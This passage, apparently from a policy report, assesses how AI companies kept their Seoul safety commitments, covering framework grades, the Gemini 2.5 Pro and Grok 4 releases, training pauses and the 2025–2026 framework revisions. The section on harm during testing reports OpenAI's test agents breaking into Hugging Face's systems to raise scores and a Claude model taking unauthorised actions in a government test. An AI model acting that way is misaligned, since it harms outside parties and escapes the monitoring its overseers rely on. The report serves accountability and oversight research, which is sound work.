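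The AI Safety Index supports this explanation, because the same panel graded both the frameworks and the companies' wider conduct. It put Google DeepMind only one step above Meta on safety frameworks, with a C to Meta's C-, but three steps above on risk assessment and four on information sharing. The comparison is imperfect because the panel gave its grades a year after AI Lab Watch did, and Meta had published a fuller framework in the meantime. Still, if the difference came only from having different graders, it would be surprising for one panel to find the two companies so close on frameworks and so far apart on risk assessment.

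Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's ranking deserves much less attention. Meta scored higher in three of the four parts, but Google DeepMind nearly made up the difference by scoring seven points higher on risk treatment. SaferAI gave Meta 50% for its halt policy and Google DeepMind 10%. Since the policy makes up 3.25% of the total, the 40-point gap gave Meta a 1.3-point advantage. If SaferAI had given both companies 50%, Google DeepMind would probably have ranked higher.

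SaferAI could reasonably have done so, since METR credited both frameworks with conditions for halting. SaferAI also changed Meta's mark for halting by 25 points between versions of its study. The safest reading of its scores is that the two frameworks were about equally good. Judging by the public evidence available in July 2025, Google DeepMind was doing considerably more of the work that frameworks are supposed to lead to.

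OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rank in a different order on the two report cards, for similar reasons. SaferAI scored OpenAI's framework 13 points above Google DeepMind's. AI Lab Watch put OpenAI slightly ahead on risk assessment and well ahead on sharing information, but Google DeepMind led by about four points overall because it scored higher on research, planning and work on scheming. That lead depends partly on how AI Lab Watch weights its categories. Dropping research and spreading its weight over the other categories would cut the lead to about one point, and moving all of that weight to information sharing would put OpenAI ahead.

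### What the graders agree on

SaferAI, the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch all grade Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All three rank Anthropic first and xAI last among the five.

| Company | SaferAI (frameworks only) | AI Safety Index (frameworks domain) | AI Safety Index (overall) | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 17% |
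| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | 3% |

The order in the middle barely changes either. Compared with the index, SaferAI swaps Google DeepMind and Meta, and AI Lab Watch swaps Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The three rankings agree more closely than one might expect, given that they come from a study of documents, a panel of experts and one person's website.

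The graders aren't fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute has used SaferAI's ratings as evidence, and all of the graders worry about catastrophic risk. They may favour Anthropic partly because it describes the problem in much the same terms. Anthropic leads by only one point in SaferAI's scoring of the frameworks themselves.

Academic researchers who scored companies on another pledge ranked a different company first. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, used public disclosures to judge how well companies had kept eight promises they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. OpenAI has now scored 83%, 33% and 17% in report cards from the same year. None of these figures is the share of its Seoul commitments that it kept, and they can't be meaningfully compared without knowing what each grader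 was looking for.

IBM's results differ even more. It scored 95 in the latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades how much companies disclose about their models. The average for the thirteen companies was 41. But IBM had published no framework for severe risks, so it had not said when it would stop developing or deploying a model, and it was probably one of the six companies that got an F from the Midas Project.

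The graders agree more closely in their criticisms of the frameworks than in their scores. The Midas Project called the thresholds vague, SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for defining them in words, and the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable or quantitative. The institute also told OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Readers can check each of these gaps in the companies' own documents.

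The highest grade that any of the three report cards gave a framework was a B-. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute both saw some value in Anthropic's framework but called for further work on it. SaferAI's best score was only 34%. None of the three found a framework that it would recommend to the other companies as it stood.

Twelve of the twenty signatories, including Amazon and NVIDIA, appear in neither the AI Safety Index nor AI Lab Watch, and there is much less evidence about them. SaferAI graded six of the twelve, but only on their frameworks, so their conduct remains largely unexamined. The Midas Project's tracker covered another four (IBM, Samsung, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute). None of the four graders has scored the last two, 01.AI and MiniMax.

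## What companies did when models were released

Twelve signatories have a framework, but the public has seen only a handful of cases in which following it might have put a company at a disadvantage. In two of the best documented cases, Google and xAI each released a leading model in 2025 and published its safety information weeks later.

The Seoul signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can do. In paragraph VIII, they also promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks. Neither promise has a deadline, so it is hard to call late disclosure a breach, even though it is easy to criticise.

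### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". According to TIME, Google published the first model card 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety tests, and a version with detailed results on 28 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that one governance expert called the first card "meager" and "worrisome".

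Google explained that the release was "experimental", a limited release meant to collect feedback first. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model left this stage. By then, Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, so the release doesn't seem to have been limited.

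Google reported in the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the model had reached none of the capability thresholds in the company's framework. It had, however, reached an "alert threshold" for cyberattacks, a lower score that Google uses as an early warning. On one set of hacking tasks, the March model solved 75 of the 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google said it was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent tests and faster work on mitigations.

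This is roughly how a framework is supposed to work. Google sets its alerts well below the real thresholds, so that if a model stays under an alert, its successor is unlikely to cross the threshold before the next round of tests. Google relied on this reasoning for Gemini 2.5, writing that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that the new model would stay under the thresholds. The reasoning assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly between tests, and here the assumption held. Still, companies should report publicly when a model reaches an alert, and people had been using Gemini 2.5 for weeks before they could read that it had.

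On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians wrote to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), from the activist group PauseAI UK, contains the text and a list of signatories, which has since grown to 63. The parliamentarians based their case on paragraph VIII, objecting that the model card had no substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. They asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

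Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson said that models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI" as part of Google's development process (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google gave TIME more detail, naming three other outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and saying that U.K. AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March.

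The two statements are consistent only if Google counts the "experimental" period as development. The Seoul text doesn't define deployment, so Google can count the period that way, but the parliamentarians' definition is closer to what most people would understand by "deployment".

Their charge under paragraph VIII is weaker than it looks. The paragraph asks companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part, and Google's card of 28 April did mention third-party testers without naming them, which may be enough. The commitments also don't require companies to give any government a model before release. Google's conduct fits worse with the broader promise of public transparency, because the testers' names came out only after five months and a letter from Parliament. There is no sign that Google released a model above its own thresholds, but outsiders have only Doshi's word that the tests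 came before the release.

Other companies also published late or brief safety reports. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That argument has some basis in the Seoul definition of frontier AI, since OpenAI's reasoning models were ahead of GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Google could not easily have made the same argument, because it advertised its model as the best. Google DeepMind now publishes separate safety reports for its frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

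### Grok 4

xAI had made a more specific promise than Google, though a heavily hedged one. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) said that it intended to run a list of tests on future models before releasing them. It also listed the results among the things it "may publish" on major new releases. The draft covered only models "not currently in development", and Grok 4 came out five months later, so xAI could argue that the draft never applied to it. This would be a poor defence. The signatories were supposed to have a framework by February 2025, and one that skips the company's next flagship model would not have been much use.

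xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card. The company did not respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had done no testing and said it had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

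xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the model's release. xAI seems to have published it quietly, because TIME still reported on 29 August that Grok 4 had no safety report. In the card, xAI reported scores well above almost all the example limits in its draft.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Comparison given in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical virology) | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models | 60% |
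| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 | 87% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in lab protocols) | 20% | 38.4% for experts | 47% |
| CyBench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% for the leading model, with ten tries | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity knowledge) | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 | 79% |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | under 50% | None | 43% |

The scores are for the version xAI sells to developers. The public version scored higher on the virology test, at 71%.

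The table doesn't quite prove that xAI released a model past its own thresholds, although it looks like an admission of that. When xAI wrote the draft, other models, including the almost two-year-old GPT-4, were already above four of the limits. Limits that low make more sense for what a model will do with its safeguards on than for its raw capabilities, and xAI wrote in the draft that safeguards are adequate "only if" performance stays within the thresholds. But xAI ran the card's tests of dangerous knowledge with the safeguards removed, so on this reading it never published the numbers that would show whether Grok 4 had passed. xAI had also called the limits examples, and the only one in the table that it kept in the final framework was the limit for MASK, which Grok 4 met.

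The better evidence against xAI concerns its safeguards. In the card, xAI described Grok 4's biology skills as the area of highest concern and said it had therefore put filters for biological weapons on all its products. It concluded that "with these mitigations" the overall risk was low, which depends on the filters having been in place and working. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. About a week after xAI published the card, the model still answered a plain request for instructions for making a nerve agent, though it stopped soon afterwards.

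AI Lab Watch also noticed that xAI had edited the card on 21 or 22 August without changing the date. The deleted passage said that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Grok 4 and largely confirmed xAI's findings. It said that without safeguards the model posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. xAI kept the claim that third-party testing had found the model less skilled at hacking than a human professional, but no longer named the tester. xAI has not explained the change.

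If AI Lab Watch is right about July, xAI probably broke paragraph IV by deploying a model that needed safeguards before it had any that worked. That would be a much more serious failure than publishing a model card late. The evidence is one critic's informal testing, which nobody can now repeat on the July version, but xAI had not replied to the criticism when AI Lab Watch published it.

xAI's reporting has since improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes tests for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the company carried out under its newer framework.

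### Safeguards that a threshold triggered

Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same problem in 2025 and handled it better. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had never used before. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous answers about weapons as the model produces them, and tightened the security of the weights. The same day, it released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the older standard.

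On 17 July, the same month Grok 4 came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability for biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Treating the model as High capability activated the safeguards that the framework requires at that level.

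These are the clearest cases of a framework changing what a company did. Anthropic's policy required it to act as it did, while OpenAI's safety committee could have interpreted the inconclusive evidence the other way. If the British institute was right that Grok 4 was about as dangerous as its peers, OpenAI and xAI had similar evidence that summer and responded to it very differently.

Anyone can try to get past the filters, and researchers do, but outsiders cannot check the security of the weights in the same way or see how the companies decided that the remaining risk was low enough. Neither company had to hold back a finished model long enough for the public to notice. In both cases, the threshold affected how the company released the model, but apparently not whether it did.

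### Has any company halted?

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a signatory stopping the development or deployment of a model because it had crossed a threshold in its framework and no mitigation was enough. Companies have paused for other reasons, mostly in 2026.

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its first product | Its first Claude model, for about six months | Unsure how safe the new technology was |
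| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training, for two weeks | Its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including one in a British government test |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To reach a higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse need to improve |

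The first of these, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described to the Council on Foreign Relations, came before both the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's own framework, so the company held the model back without having promised to.

The two pauses in the summer of 2026 followed real break-ins. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed its own pause about a month later. Both companies stopped after something had gone wrong, whereas a threshold is meant to make a company stop beforehand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable,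 verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic's decision in November comes closer to the original idea. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that improve model capabilities to safety projects.

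Anthropic judged its protections too weak for its next model and chose to wait until they were stronger, as METR had described in 2023. It did so nine months after removing the promise to pause from its framework, so it did more than it had committed to, whereas the usual worry is that companies will do less. But Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay, and it will decide when the standard has been met. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time it would have needed anyway.

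Anthropic's pause on general releases is the closest recorded match to the Seoul promise. Keeping a capable model from the public until its filters are good enough follows the ordinary rule of paragraph IV. Customers would also notice if Anthropic broke its promise to pause, which isn't true of most promises about training.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. A small effect isn't surprising, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors haven't stopped.

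Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week pause would give up almost half of it. His claim is compatible with the forecasters' estimate, since he was describing what Anthropic would lose and they were estimating how much everyone else would benefit. Together they make a fairly good case that a company pausing alone gives up a lot relative to the benefit, which is also the argument companies make for their competitor clauses. The estimate doesn't include any benefit from better security or alignment in the model itself, which was Anthropic's stated purpose.

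### Harm during testing

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in the frameworks. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated despite being meant to run in isolation from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Redwood Research, another outside group OpenAI brought in, attributed the behaviour to a drive for high scores and saw no longer-term scheme behind it.

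OpenAI hadn't released anything, so the safeguards that its framework requires before external deployment didn't apply. Its cybersecurity safeguards also cover large-scale internal use, but it is debatable whether a test with more than a thousand agents counts. The framework was evidently written with employees doing ordinary work in mind. The break-in was also far below what OpenAI calls severe harm.

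Any company that waits for test results before applying safeguards has this problem. Developers test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and they test a version that rarely refuses. The model is therefore least restrained when the developer doesn't yet know how capable it is, and the safeguards come too late to cover the test.

The other frameworks don't obviously fill this gap either. The common elements METR found across the twelve include securing the weights and adding mitigations for deployment, but not containing a model during its own evaluation. Securing the weights is mostly meant to prevent theft, not to stop a model from getting out of its test environment.

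The Seoul text is broader than the frameworks on this point. Paragraph IV covers developing a model as well as deploying it, and paragraph I calls for risk assessment during training "as appropriate". A test that endangers outsiders arguably falls under both, but the halt in paragraph IV depends on thresholds for severe risks, and no company had set one for a break-in of this size.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model had kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Outside testing, which the Seoul signatories promised to take into account, can therefore cause harm as well as limit it.

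OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with controls on testing. According to Nolan, OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and ends the task. These measures are more concrete than most of those in the frameworks. Adler thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

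The public knows far more about these incidents than about the decisions to release Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because outsiders were the victims and partly because the companies let independent investigators in afterwards.

### The White House commitments

Individual cases can't show how often companies keep their commitments, and nobody has measured this systematically for the Seoul commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang and colleagues comes closest. It scores sixteen companies on the White House pledge, ten of which also signed the Seoul commitments.

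The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. Since companies earned slightly more than half of the points, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so 76% is respectable, but the scoring still left a lot of room for judgement.

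| Seoul signatory | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| NVIDIA | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection | 37% |

These ten average 63%, compared with about 35% for the six companies that didn't sign in Seoul. The difference probably has more to do with what the companies make than with whether they signed, because the six include Apple, Adobe and Salesforce, which aren't mainly developers of frontier models.

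Companies did best on the promises that required little of them. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Fourteen got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, which also matters a great deal for the Seoul commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure can be right. There were three indicators, and none of the other five companies met all of them, so the group could have earned at most 10 of 48 points, or 21%.

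A zero means that a company hadn't published evidence of protecting its weights, though it may still have protected them, and companies have good reasons not to publish much about this. The study also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that worked against it. It therefore measures how far companies documented their promises, which overlaps with keeping them but isn't the same. Google had one of the best scores on evidence from 2024, and three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

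Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a pledge on what they did to keep each promise and what they would have done anyway. The Seoul signatories made a general promise of transparency but had no duty to publish such a report.

### Compliance reviews

The companies could answer most of the open questions in these cases. Google knows when it finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI knows what safeguards Grok 4 had in July. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose giving an independent reviewer access to internal information to check whether a company had followed its own framework. Judging the quality of the framework would require a different kind of review.

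A reviewer could start with organisation charts and published policies, then read internal reports, interview staff, and finally inspect monitoring systems and code. The most thorough method is to turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check each one, which is much easier when the framework is precise. For Grok 4, the reviewer might ask for dated test results, the record of who approved the release, and proof that the filters were running on the day of release.

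Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they know an auditor is coming. A review could also reassure competitors, which matters when several companies judge their own safeguards by what others have released. The main drawbacks are cost, security risks and false confidence. Reviewers would see sensitive material, and one study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A favorable review could also be misleading if staff held back in interviews or the reviewer missed something.

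The public would learn only as much from a review as the company agrees to disclose. In the minimal version the paper describes, an accounting firm reads the company's policies and organisation charts, the company announces that a review took place, and no decisions are delayed because of the findings. In the most ambitious version, accountants and technical experts examine the systems themselves every year, and the company publishes a summary and postpones certain decisions until it complies in key areas. Only the most ambitious version would have helped much with Grok 4.

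Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by the time the paper came out, but it is unclear whether either has published one. The 2026 investigations by METR and Redwood Research show that outsiders can get useful access to a leading developer. But they examined how the agents had behaved, and a company can allow this after an accident without letting anyone check an ordinary release.

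## How the frameworks were revised in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have all rewritten their safety frameworks since the start of 2025. The new versions often cover more kinds of risk or commit companies to more disclosure, but they tend to be less firm about when a company will stop. A revision strengthens a framework if it obliges the company to do more or makes its conduct easier to check, and many revisions strengthen a framework in some ways while weakening it in others.

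### xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025

| Revision | Stronger | Weaker | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | A limit on how often a model may answer restricted biology and chemistry questions | No commitment to external testing; no numerical limits for hacking; "may" in place of "would" | Limits on what a model knows gave way to limits on what it answers |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 (February to September 2025) | A capability level for harmful manipulation; wider coverage of misalignment; safety reviews of some large internal deployments | Vaguer thresholds; a new comparison with competitors' models | Levels for evading oversight remain "illustrative" |
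| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | More detailed criteria for judging safeguards | Persuasion dropped as a tracked risk; a testing schedule dropped; a new competitor clause | Four risk levels reduced to two |

xAI had good reason to replace the limits in its draft, which older models had already exceeded. But it finished the new framework on 20 August 2025, the date on its model card for Grok 4, which had also scored above most of the old limits. xAI may have learned that the limits were badly chosen, or it may have moved them because its model had passed them. Both could be true.

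xAI's change from "would" to "may" is harder to defend. In February, the company wrote that it would temporarily shut down a system that unjustifiably raised the likelihood of a catastrophe. In August, it made even a temporary shutdown optional.

Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyberattacks became both broader and vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 had a level for models that cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. In version 3.0, a model reaches the level if it helps enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new wording is closer to what people care about, but a tester could at least try to measure a tenfold cost reduction.

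OpenAI's most important change was to how it assessed residual risk. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI scored each model again after adding safeguards. It could deploy the model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. This was close to what the signatories promised in paragraph IV. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the second score with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The old scores also depended on judgement, so the practical difference may be small, but OpenAI gave up a fixed threshold set in advance.

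### The frameworks of 2026

OpenAI still relies on its April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind has added to its own, and Meta and xAI have replaced theirs. As of December 2025, Microsoft and Amazon still had firm promises to hold back dangerous models.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found the newest frameworks more detailed but thought that four of the five leading developers had weakened or removed their commitments to pause. Anthropic's framework is the clearest example.

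### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI analysis by Williams and Freund, notes that the policy had one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

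Anthropic widened this exception into its competitor clause in version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, five months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. The promise Anthropic dropped in 2026 was therefore already conditional.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also listed the Seoul commitments among the pledges the policy helped satisfy. Anthropic left both statements out of version 3.0.

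### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For models that could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic's own plan is nearly the same as its recommendation to developers. It will keep the filters, access controls and security it introduced in 2025. The plan and the recommendation differ much more for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models protect the weights even from the best-resourced states and stop their own staff, including the chief executive, from getting round the rules. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious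 security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and report on the results.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, subject to the competitor clause | A duty to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Weaker |
| Security against theft by states | Required for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress | Recommended for the industry | Weaker |
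| A case that a misaligned model's risks are acceptable | Required once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Recommended, mostly at higher levels of capability | Weaker |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed | Weaker |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No threshold of its own | A threshold, with reports on capabilities and monitoring | Stronger |
| Overall risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A regular report on all public models and some internal ones | Stronger |
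| Going ahead because competitors pose similar risks | Inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Get approval from both | Stronger |
| Future safeguards | Required, but mostly undefined | Dated public goals that aren't binding | Unclear |

Appendix A contains the two remaining duties to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay as needed to match their protections.

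Neither duty applies when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when Anthropic is most likely to feel pressure. Anthropic isn't safely ahead in that case, and its competitors aren't all careful. Neither duty applies if a competitor is close behind and Anthropic can't tell how careful it is, either. The appendix also requires Anthropic to make a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar cost, but Anthropic doesn't have to delay anything while it tries.

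The duties also apply only to highly capable models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that crossed a biological threshold but not this one would not trigger a delay under the appendix. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing biological safeguards, but Williams and Freund found it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't.

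Anthropic intends three new practices to make up for its weaker commitment to halt. One, the **Frontier Safety Roadmap**, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

In its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger that remains from its models after mitigations and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but relies on its competitors' conduct to justify continuing, it must describe the comparison with them and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when one of its models poses significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

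Anthropic's framework requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that would keep an outside researcher from judging its conclusions. The reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete version and publish their assessment of both the report and its redactions. This is much more serious outside scrutiny than the Seoul text requires, though the reviewers can't stop a release.

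### Anthropic's reasons

The central argument, which extends the case for competitor clauses, is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Keeping a commitment to pause could then leave the world worse off.

Anthropic also argued in its announcement that the thresholds were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. It could still take precautions, but it found such evidence too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.

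The higher safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

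Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, has also argued that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. A company that can admit the danger without having to stop may describe it more honestly. This is a good argument for separating the assessment of risk from the decision about how to respond, but it would support having outsiders assess the risk at least as well as it supports dropping the pause.

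Anthropic's experience with the old policy is mixed evidence for its case. The company credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters and says the 2025 safeguards proved feasible. A firm requirement therefore seems to have worked when the company could meet it. Anthropic claims the next requirements would have been different in kind, but it dropped them before it had tried and failed to meet them.

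### The Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis

Williams and Freund's first reaction to Anthropic's policy change was "rather negative", but they became more positive as they studied the details. They say Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it begins with modest commitments and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

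They defend the revision by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

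They still think the loss matters. A pause by a leading company would be a credible sign that the danger was real, because it would cost the company money, and it might push governments to act. A report that the risk is unacceptable would get much less attention if the company carried on. Other companies could also copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. And they argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

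Some of their suggestions don't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. These would have burdened Anthropic much less than a pause, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why it left them out.

### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of Anthropic's reasoning but holds that the company broke a promise. Mowshowitz objects that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic, support it or trust voluntary policies, and can't undo those decisions. Mowshowitz doesn't argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would.

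The evidence for this is fairly strong. When a critic complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Hubinger has since said he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move.

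Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who follows AI governance, said that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit staff worried about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but agreed that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. Thomas called this "pretty poor judgement" and accepted some of the blame. He thinks the new policy is better than the old one.

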